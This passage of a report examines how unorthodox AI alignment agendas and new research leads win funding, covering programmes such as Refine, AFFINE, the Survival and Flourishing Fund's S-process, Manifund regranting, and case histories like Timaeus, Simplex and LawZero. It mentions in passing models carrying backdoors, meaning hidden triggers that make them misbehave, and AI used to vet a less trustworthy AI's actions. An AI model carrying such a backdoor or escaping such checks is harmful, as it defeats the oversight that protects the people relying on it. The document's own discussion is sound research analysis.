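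He was pleased with much else about the programme. The five participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several alignment researchers told him the participants now understood the problem deeply, though other researchers were negative. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme.

Shimi blamed the failure on not trying hard enough to get the kind of participants he wanted. He had advertised on websites and chat servers used by effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants resembled each other and he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have pushed harder for four traits: wanting to start conceptual research at once, coping with the emotional and financial strain of independent work, generating ideas, and changing one's mind after mistakes. Most participants did well on these, but each had at least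 one to improve.

His last criticism was of the teaching, in which he had mostly discussed his own ideas about method and commented on proposals. He now thought participants should begin by attacking existing models of alignment and getting a quick overview of the state of the art. Otherwise, the mentor has to spend a lot of time translating each idea into something relevant to alignment.

This advice is in some tension with the reason for founding Refine, because learning the state of the art can also lead people to adopt the field's usual picture of the problem. If people need to learn it before their ideas become relevant, then some proposals from outsiders are weak because the outsiders don't know enough yet, as the quality explanation would predict.

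Shimi also came to doubt the goal of producing new researchers. He wrote that it leaves them to answer the hardest question, which is what it would take to solve alignment. He preferred to work on that question himself with his team at Conjecture, and planned no second cohort. He added that MATS and other programmes had grown since he conceived Refine. When a commenter pointed out that MATS puts no special emphasis on new agendas, Shimi replied that the main thing he didn't expect MATS to cover was recruiting very different kinds of people.

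### What a cohort of five can show

Refine's result of zero out of five rules out very little. If each participant has a probability *p* of becoming the kind of researcher Shimi wanted, the chance that none of the five does is (1 − *p*)^5. That chance is 59% when *p* is 10% and 33% when *p* is 20%, and it drops below 5% only when *p* is above about 45%. A programme that turned one participant in ten into a researcher like Kosoy would be well worth its cost, yet most of its cohorts of five would produce none.

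Even so, the conformity explanation doesn't easily account for this result. For three months the participants had money, housing and a mentor who wanted strange ideas, so rejection can't explain why none of them came up with a radically different agenda. The quality explanation is simpler, since it holds that new agendas are hard to invent, though Wentworth might answer that people recruited from the usual communities had already learned to avoid the hard problems.

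Three months is also a short time, and some participants did more later. In 2023, Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a European non-profit, to work on QACI, an agenda for mathematically specifying a goal that would be safe to give to a superintelligence. Leake announced that several researchers intended to join full-time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists grants to Orthogonal that total $713,000 once overlapping awards are removed.

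Leake had become a research lead with her own agenda and enough money to hire. Shimi might still not have counted her, since Orthogonal works within agent foundations and largely shares MIRI's view of the risk. Orthogonal is not among the fund's published recommendations for 2024 or 2025, but there could be many reasons for that, including that it didn't apply.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel went on to build up the theoretical side of the field. In 2025, he announced the second ILIAD conference and an agent foundations meeting at Carnegie Mellon University, and joined MATS's mentor advisors. Linda Linsefors ran projects at AI Safety Camp. So at least three of the five later led something, though two of those three mostly created places for other people's research. Not much of this can be credited to Refine, because two of its participants were already deeply involved in the field.

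### AFFINE and PIBBSS

Linsefors was also one of 19 mentors at a seminar that AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, held in 2026. Thirty people, most with a background in science or mathematics, spent a month thinking about the foundations of alignment. The organisers share much of Wentworth's diagnosis. They add that most training programmes require results within months, which a newcomer can only produce by accepting somebody else's account of the problem.

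The organisers asked for no output at all, but the participants didn't believe them and tried to guess and provide what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually solved this by saying openly that they wanted ambitious theory, with nothing empirical and nothing that anyone could make much progress on in a month.

This is a small piece of evidence for the conformity explanation, because it shows people adjusting to an imagined judge before anyone has judged them. The solution is less reassuring, because participants told to avoid experiments are also following a preference, though a different one from most funders'.

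AFFINE relied on mentors less than Refine did. Participants used an app to mark the topics they could explain, and mostly taught each other. The organisers think apprenticeship scales badly and discourages the independence needed to found a new agenda. They also expect AI systems to improve faster at solving well-specified problems than at working out what the problem is, which would make people with the second skill more valuable.

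Participants rated their likelihood of recommending the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. But Refine's participants were also delighted, so high ratings don't predict new agendas. It is too early to know whether AFFINE will produce any. Its organisers are planning another seminar and a fellowship that gives people longer to think. The fellowship is probably more important, because a participant who leaves after a month with a half-developed idea faces the same funders as before.

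PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, addresses the narrow recruitment that Shimi complained about. The acronym stood for "Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems", and its fellowship brings researchers who study such systems into AI safety. Shimi thought its group was more varied than his, but that it too had struggled to recruit from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. Better advertising might therefore not have been enough for Refine to recruit a sociologist. He also noted that PIBBSS wasn't necessarily trying to create new approaches, so it would be unfair to judge its fellows by the standard he used for his own.

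### AE Studio pays for its own ideas

AE Studio, the consultancy that surveyed alignment researchers, doesn't need a grantmaker's approval because it funds research from its profits. It had about 150 staff when it announced an alignment programme in late 2023. Until then it had invested in brain-computer interfaces, which it hoped would eventually make people clever enough to solve problems like alignment. It changed course because it came to expect advanced AI sooner.

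AE Studio argued that researchers had explored only a small part of the possible approaches. It said the popular agendas might be local maxima, better than anything similar but worse than something quite different, so it made sense to try many neglected ideas. The company listed ten, which it called first guesses, and offered small prizes for other people's ideas. Its list included studying how the brain produces empathy and building something similar into AI, using brain signals to train AI systems, and scaling up designs that are provably safe. It also included work other than research, such as lobbying governments to pay for alignment research and funding safety start-ups.

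Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the programme has 15 full-time staff, nearly twice the 2025 count for agent foundations. It lists three papers. One develops "self-other overlap", an idea from the original ten that tries to make models more honest by bringing their internal representations of themselves and others closer together. Another uses concepts from mechanics to describe language models, and the third studies when models report subjective experience.

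So an unorthodox programme with secure funding did produce research, though few would-be leads own a profitable consultancy that could fund such work. This result would support the conformity explanation only if other groups had also taken up the research, and three papers by the company's own staff aren't evidence of that. The programme's selection is also biased towards methods that make AI both safer and more capable, which suits a business but would exclude an agenda whose conclusion is that companies should slow down.

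### Bringing in senior people from other fields

Governments have backed unfamiliar agendas on a larger scale, mostly by recruiting people who were already senior. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, funded 60 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute's staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans, budgets and explanations of how the work would make AI safer before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. This help should be especially useful to outsiders, who may have a good method but not know how to connect it to alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund could reject an applicant who had the same difficulty without explaining why.

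The institute describes three of the funded projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including the question of what a system should remember or deliberately forget.
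- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

Bengio was already prominent in AI safety. The others are well-established professors who bring ideas from economics, physics and neuroscience. The institute chose these projects to illustrate its range and may have picked the most famous names, so the other 57 projects could include more junior leads. But the shortlisting criteria included the team's capability, which favours people with a track record.

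The project has shown that respected outsiders will apply in large numbers when a funder invites them, and that reviewers will accept some of their ideas. This is good for the supply of research leads, because professors already know how to direct a group and their students may later lead groups themselves. The project provides much less evidence about how unknown theorists without professorships would fare, and the conformity explanation is mostly about them.

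The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder and one of the project's backers, funded its own programme, Safeguarded AI, differently. It appointed David Dalrymple as programme director and gave the programme £59 million. His agenda was to build AI systems whose actions come with mathematical guarantees of safety, relative to an explicit model of the world. Once his thesis had convinced ARIA, he could pay other teams to work on it. This gives an unorthodox lead far more room than a series of small grants, but an agency can fund only a few programmes of this size, and it is unlikely to choose a newcomer to direct one.

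### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

A funder can also help unorthodox applicants by changing how it combines its evaluators' opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process ("simulation process"). Jaan Tallinn, the main funder, picks the evaluators, who are called recommenders. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be, depending on how much the applicant already has. The recommenders then discuss and revise their curves.

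Software then allocates the money by cycling through the recommenders. At each turn, one recommender's next $1,000 goes to the applicant who ranks highest on that person's curves, given everything awarded so far. This continues until the recommenders' budgets run out. The funder sets each recommender's budget after seeing the evaluations, so recommenders in effect compete to convince him (*Considerations against s-process philanthropy*).

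An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from averaging. Three recommenders have $100,000 each, and four projects each want $100,000. The table shows how much each recommender values another $1,000 for each project. For simplicity, that value stays the same until the project is fully funded.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 |
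| Interpretability | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Control | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |
| New theory | 1 | 2 | 10 | 4.3 |

A panel that ranked projects by average would fund the top three and reject the theory. Under the S-process, Ana's money goes to evaluations, Ben's to interpretability and Chloe's to the theory, which gets its full $100,000. Control gets nothing, although its average is two points higher than the theory's.

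In practice, extra funding becomes less valuable as a project receives more. If the value Chloe sees in funding the theory falls by 1 for every $10,000 it receives, it reaches 7 after $30,000, and she gives her other $70,000 to control. The funder can also overrule her by giving her no budget. If he splits the $300,000 equally between Ana and Ben instead, they fully fund evaluations and interpretability and then each put their last $50,000 into control, as the panel would have done.

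Money Chloe spends on the theory can't go to control, while a reviewer who gives a paper a high score gives up nothing comparable. Her enthusiasm may therefore be more informative than the lone high scores in Wang's golden-ticket study, which did no better than a lottery, but nobody has tested this.

### Who wins money this way

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process funds some projects that most recommenders would not. In 2024, it recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute even though more than one recommender publicly objected (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

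For 2025, the fund divided its twelve recommenders into a main track of six and two tracks of three, called Freedom and Fairness. It also ran a simulated recommender that averaged all twelve recommenders' curves. PIBBSS got $1,002,000 from the Freedom track, $12,000 from the main track and nothing from the Fairness track or the simulated recommender. AI Safety Camp's $200,000 came entirely from the Freedom track.

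A few enthusiasts could recommend a million dollars for PIBBSS, but nearly all of the award depended on other donors. All except $20,000 was a matching pledge, which paid out only as PIBBSS raised the same amount elsewhere by June 2026.

The funder's confidence also matters a great deal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to recommend $2–4 million each, but Freedom ended up with $14 million and Fairness with $1.8 million.

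Agent foundations accounted for about $1.67 million of that round, or 5% of the money, although it has only about 1% of the field's staff and conference papers. The total includes $258,000 recommended for Wentworth and $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell, along with awards to AFFINE, Sam Eisenstat, James Payor and Kosoy's research group.

The simulated recommender, which averaged the panel's views, gave these theorists about 10% of its money, an even larger share than they actually received. Their funding therefore didn't depend on a few champions or on a rule that protects minority views, at least with this panel, which included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. Tallinn's choice of recommenders may have helped them more than the turn-taking did.

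### Too many applications and too little time

An unknown applicant first has to get a recommender's attention. Applicants are guaranteed consideration only if they receive a "speculation grant", a quick early award from a separate group of grantmakers, which had to be at least $10,000 in 2024. A single grantmaker can provide it, which should help unusual projects. But these grantmakers get their money back when the recommenders later approve of their choices, so they have a reason to back projects they think the recommenders will like.

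In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) compared being a recommender to playing blitz chess. He had well over 100 charities to evaluate, and about $1 million depended on his decisions. He read most applications once and moved on. He was most confident when someone he trusted was running a project or vouching for it, or when he could check an impressive result himself. He said this clearly favoured insiders and that he had probably not corrected for it enough.

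Mowshowitz tried to help projects that other funders would find hard to understand, and he kept funding agent foundations, though less eagerly than in 2021. He still found it hard to back abstract mathematics on the chance that it would change the world, especially when organisations had to justify themselves at each renewal.

The workload has grown since. A recommender in the 2026 round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the fund had asked recommenders to take a first look at up to 200 applications in an hour, or about 18 seconds each. The critic thought they had read no application in full, and said recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Some recommenders' curves also misstated their views. One recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until the critic objected.

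The fund confirmed that there had been about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 and divided the work among themselves. The critic, who thought the grants themselves were moderately good, hoped that donors would switch to Habryka's new system if it proved better. *Lightcone Commons* builds on the same software, so it will need another way to solve the shortage of attention.

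That shortage may undo much of the S-process's benefit for unorthodox leads. Under the rule, a project needs only one recommender to see its value, but a recommender with 18 seconds will see value most easily in a project they already know.

### Regranting

Manifund avoids the crowded annual round by giving individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets to award as they see fit. If Chloe were a regrantor, she could fund the new theory as soon as she heard about it, without convincing Tallinn or discussing it with Ana and Ben.

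The main argument for regranting is that knowledge of good opportunities is scattered. Someone who would never work full-time as a grantmaker may know two or three excellent researchers whom no foundation has noticed. Giving budgets to fifty such people is also easier than hiring and training fifty professional grantmakers, and the funder can give more money to those who choose well.

Regrantors mostly find people through their own contacts, so regranting doesn't much help a theorist who has few connections. The grants are also usually too small to pay for a team.

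Raising the budgets of successful regrantors works well when success is visible within a year or so, as it often is for an evaluation or a new organisation. But a regrantor who supported Alice, Wentworth's imaginary newcomer, through several years on a hard problem would have no results to show when Manifund next decided whose budget to increase.

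## Agendas that began outside the mainstream

In 2023, four Manifund regrantors funded the first work on singular learning theory as an approach to alignment. Three years later, the leaders of that work helped to found Resolution, which holds Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. The histories of this agenda and five others give some idea of what wins support for an unfamiliar programme, and whether someone without a reputation can get it.

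### Singular learning theory

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. Many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, which breaks an assumption behind much of classical statistics. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with such models. Roughly speaking, the theory predicts that learning will favour whichever solution has the lowest value of

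*n* × *L* + *λ* × log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average error, and *λ* measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a complexity of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.09 and a complexity of 50. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower total (1,092 against 1,361), but with 100,000, the complex one does (9,576 against 10,115). A network should therefore learn in stages, switching from one kind of solution to another. Researchers in developmental interpretability, the agenda built on this idea, look for these switches during training to understand what the finished model has learned.

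Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne with dozens of published papers, first proposed the agenda. Jesse Hoogland, who had a master's degree in physics and had co-founded a health-technology company, introduced the theory to alignment researchers together with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Refine's participants. They held a summit in 2023 for about 40 people in person and 140 online. The team, which had no other money yet, then asked on Manifund for six months' funding to find out whether the agenda was viable.

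The four regrantors gave $143,200, according to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. They included Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had mentored Hoogland, and Ryan Kidd of MATS, where Hoogland had been a fellow. Richardson, who works for Manifund, credits the grants with speeding up the research by months, which suggests that the team might eventually have found money elsewhere.

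The team launched Timaeus in October 2023 with four people. In one experiment, Timaeus trained small networks on a set of regression problems. When the set was medium-sized, the networks first learned a general method and later switched to memorising the problems, as the theory would predict if memorising was more accurate but more complex. One of the group's main doubts about the agenda had been whether its measurements would work on large models, and it got them to work on models with billions of parameters.

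In January 2025, about 15 months after Timaeus launched, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,557,000 for its running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). Timaeus said it had only recently become able to apply its research directly to safety. So its largest backer funded it for successfully predicting how networks learn, before anyone knew whether those predictions would make AI safer.

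Even then, other support was patchy. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that an appeal on Manifund for $670,000 raised only $80,680. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, including $195,000 from the small Freedom track. The simulated recommender that averaged everyone's opinions contributed $1,000, so a funder that relied on average opinion would have given the group almost nothing.

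Murfet left a tenured post to work on the agenda. In 2026, Timaeus merged into Resolution. Hoogland is a good example of a new research lead who had no doctorate and emerged from an unorthodox programme, but he had a professor as a partner and a former mentor among his first funders.

### Simplex and computational mechanics

Paul Riechers and Adam Shai brought computational mechanics, a branch of physics, to interpretability. Suppose a machine switches between three hidden states and prints symbols as it goes. Someone who sees only the symbols can't be sure which state the machine is in. The best they can do is keep a probability for each state and update all three with Bayes' rule after every symbol. Because the three probabilities add up to one, they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For some machines, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at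 smaller and smaller scales.

Riechers and Shai predicted that a language model trained on those symbols would contain the same fractal in its internal activity, and they found it there. When their organisation, Simplex, asked for money to hire four researchers, their post about the result was the most upvoted of 2024 on the Alignment Forum. Simplex then had a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

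Simplex's founders were experienced researchers who were new to alignment. Riechers had a doctorate in theoretical physics and more than 15 papers, and had turned down a tenure-track post. Shai had spent over a decade in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford. The founders also include MATS alumni, so Simplex had a connection to the field's usual pipeline.

By August 2025, Simplex had a grant from the Astera Institute, a private research organisation (Mahalingam, 2025, *Understanding intelligence*). Simplex now hires through Astera, whose endowment exceeds $3 billion. Astera's advertisement for a research scientist at Simplex says the team is especially interested in people whom traditional hiring might overlook, although it prefers applicants with a doctorate or equivalent (Astera Institute, *Research Scientist*).

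### Interpretability's early years

Chris Olah, who did much to establish the field of reverse-engineering neural networks, had no university degree. He became known for a blog that explained neural networks unusually clearly, and then joined Google Brain, Google's AI research group. There he and his colleagues made pictures of what individual parts of an image-recognition network responded to. In March 2020, his team at OpenAI argued that researchers could trace "circuits", small groups of connected neurons that carry out a recognisable computation. He later extended this work to language models at Anthropic, which he co-founded in 2021.

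AI companies therefore paid for this agenda from the start, and Olah didn't need a charity to agree with him. Large philanthropic support came later. A lead whose agenda succeeds can end up telling other applicants what to propose. Olah, for example, wrote the interpretability section of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for alignment proposals.

His career shows that someone without credentials can start a major agenda, but his agenda had advantages that most unorthodox programmes lack. Anyone could see from the pictures that something interesting was going on, the experiments gave quick feedback, and his employers had their own reasons to want to understand their models. A theorist whose work produces neither pictures nor better products could not have followed the same route.

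### Agent foundations after MIRI

Agent foundations lost its main institutional home because its founders stopped believing it would succeed in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, co-founded MIRI in 2000. According to MIRI, it originally aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky concluded that a more intelligent AI would not automatically be more moral. MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and began a second, engineering-heavy programme in 2017. By the end of 2020, Nate Soares considered the second programme largely a failure. Over the next two years, MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size but did not try to expand it.

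MIRI (2024) says it began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and moved into public communication and governance in 2023. In June 2024, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave to work independently. It praised their work but said Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results before advanced AI arrived. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but rejected both options.

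This decision fits neither explanation neatly. Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that the team's work would be finished soon enough, but they didn't call it bad. They also can't have rejected it for being unfamiliar, because they had set up the team and shared its view of the problem. A funder who expects advanced AI within a few years could refuse an excellent theorist over the same doubt about timing.

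One reader of the announcement objected that the pause in AI development MIRI was campaigning for would be useful only if researchers did something with the extra time. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it.

Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the split, but changed their mind after talking to the team. The commenter concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could set their own agendas and raise their own money. A third commenter thought that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might now be more willing to support the research.

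Some of that optimism proved justified. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $593,000 for the research programme of Sam Eisenstat, who had also worked on agent foundations at MIRI, with half of the money going through MIRI. In 2026, two years after agent foundations lost its place at MIRI, a group of researchers in the field joined Resolution, a well-funded organisation. According to *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, they hoped to use AI to speed up their work but worried that the organisation's efforts to automate alignment research could also make AI more capable.

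### Brain-like AI and Scientist AI

Steven Byrnes and Yoshua Bengio both argue for studying something other than the AI agents that companies are building, but they started with very different reputations.

Byrnes thinks researchers may one day build AI that learns the way the human brain does. He divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and an older part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. If scientists understood how those drives produce compassion, they might be able to give a brain-like AI something similar. Byrnes had a physics doctorate and worked as a physicist, but had no standing in AI or neuroscience. He developed his ideas in public posts, at first in his spare time.

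In 2021 he went full-time with money from Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and from a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and one winner decides where the money goes. The following year he joined Astera as a research fellow. He could therefore begin without persuading a committee. But his programme is still largely one person's work, and a salary from a sympathetic donor doesn't by itself provide a team to lead.

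Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for helping create modern neural networks. In 2023 he began arguing for AI that works like an idealised scientist. It would explain the world but have no goals of its own, so people could use it to check whether an action proposed by a less trustworthy AI was dangerous. He set out the plan at length in February 2025 and launched LawZero that June with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn.

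Donors funded LawZero before anyone had built its proposed system, even though its agenda implies that AI companies are building the wrong thing. They had good reason to back Bengio, who had supported neural networks for decades when the idea was unfashionable and turned out to be right. Hardly any aspiring research lead has a record like that.

### What won support?

| Agenda | Main leads and their standing | First money | Later support |
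|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Olah, no degree but known for his writing | Google | OpenAI, Anthropic and, from 2021, charities |
| Singular learning theory | Murfet, an established mathematician, and Hoogland, a newcomer | Four regrantors | Open Philanthropy after about 15 months |
| Computational mechanics | Riechers and Shai, experienced in other sciences | A small safety fund | Astera by August 2025 |
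| Agent foundations | Yudkowsky, self-taught; later Garrabrant and others | MIRI's founders and donors | Tallinn, then Resolution |
| Brain-like AI | Byrnes, a physicist | One researcher and a donor lottery | Astera from 2022 |
| Scientist AI | Bengio, among the most famous people in AI | Several large donors | Available from the launch |

Results mattered most for Timaeus and Simplex. Both made surprising predictions that they could test on small models within months, so funders who didn't follow the mathematics could still see whether the predictions came true. Agent foundations and brain-like AI offer few such tests, and both have relied heavily on donors who already found their arguments convincing.

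Timaeus and Simplex also applied their unfamiliar mathematics to a popular subject. Both presented their work as a better way to do interpretability, which gave reviewers something familiar to compare it with. Timaeus later took on evaluation projects with the UK AI Security Institute, partly to build the credibility it would need to influence how companies develop advanced AI. These projects may have helped the research, because they forced the group to test its ideas on real models. The two cases also suggest that it is easier to get funding for an unfamiliar method than for an unfamiliar account of the problem.

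Personal ties and single donors mattered most at the beginning. Hubinger knew Hoogland's work, and Barnes could back Byrnes without asking a panel. Some early backers don't ask for results. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a regrantor who gave $25,000 explained that the programme mainly supported "blue sky" or basic research, some of which had a low chance of paying off but might be critical if the usual approaches to alignment failed. Soares's argument for funding a hundred different agendas uses the same reasoning, and the regrantor could act on it alone.

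Most of these leads were outsiders to alignment but had already proved themselves elsewhere. Murfet, Riechers and Shai had strong research records, and Byrnes was a trained scientist with a large body of public writing. Their success is evidence against the claim that the field ignores unfamiliar ideas, but it is weaker evidence against the complaint about new leads, which is mainly about people with no such record. Olah, Hoogland and Tamsin Leake, who founded Orthogonal after Refine, come closest to that description. Of the three, only Leake built an organisation around pure theory.

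The quality explanation also fits this pattern. People who have done good research in physics or mathematics are more likely to produce a good alignment agenda, so funders should back them more often. These histories can't show whether funders rely too much on reputation, because they include hardly any equally good proposals from people without established reputations.

### Agendas that left no record

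The six agendas are also the wrong sample for estimating anyone's chances. They are known because they survived long enough to produce papers, organisations and arguments. Estimating from them alone would be survivorship bias, because it would ignore the agendas that didn't last.

Success stories alone cannot show whether newcomers with unorthodox agendas were shut out or rarely sought support. Suppose, hypothetically, that eight such agendas won lasting support, six proposed by established researchers and two by newcomers. If 10 established researchers and 40 newcomers had tried, their success rates would be 60% and 5%. If only four newcomers had tried, the newcomers' rate would be 50%. The eight success stories would be the same in both cases.

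The same bias affects the lesson about early results. Timaeus and Simplex had impressive findings before they received large grants, but other groups that received nothing may have had impressive findings too. If funders reject an idea before its first experiment, it has no findings to be judged by. Timaeus needed $143,200 to find out whether its agenda was viable. Without that money, the agenda might now look like another speculative proposal from 2023.

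Well-documented cases of would-be leads who gave up a strong programme purely for lack of money are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because someone who takes an ordinary job has little reason to write about the research they didn't do. Even successful leads don't write down all their ideas. A former MIRI employee who began working with John Wentworth in 2026 found that Wentworth had many ideas about natural abstractions that he had never properly written down. Much of his agenda would have been lost if he had quit a few years earlier.

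The closest documented case is Abram Demski, who lost his job when MIRI dropped its agent foundations team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he says that MIRI's decision, and then the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. More than a month after leaving, he had no funding. He opened a page where readers could support him directly, because he preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level to earn a salary.

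Demski continued to study the conditions under which a self-modifying AI will keep the properties that make it safe, and in 2026 he was a mentor at the AFFINE seminar. Some evidence suggests his work was good. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue, and one commenter wrote that it had taught them important things that affected their own research. But MIRI's leaders, who knew the work well, doubted that this kind of research would produce useful results in time. His case shows that a respected theorist can lose months to a funding gap, and a newcomer without savings or supporters might not have been able to continue that long.

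Timaeus's appeal for $670,000 provides rarer evidence about what happened to work that a funding shortfall helped to stop. Timaeus had proposed four projects but didn't attempt all of them, partly because it had raised so little and partly because its priorities changed. One that it never built was a method for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Someone else independently completed a similar project with a closely related technique, and it worked, so at least one of the ideas that donors left largely unfunded was probably sound. The field got the result anyway because another researcher had the same idea and the means to pursue it, which can't happen when only one person is working on an agenda.
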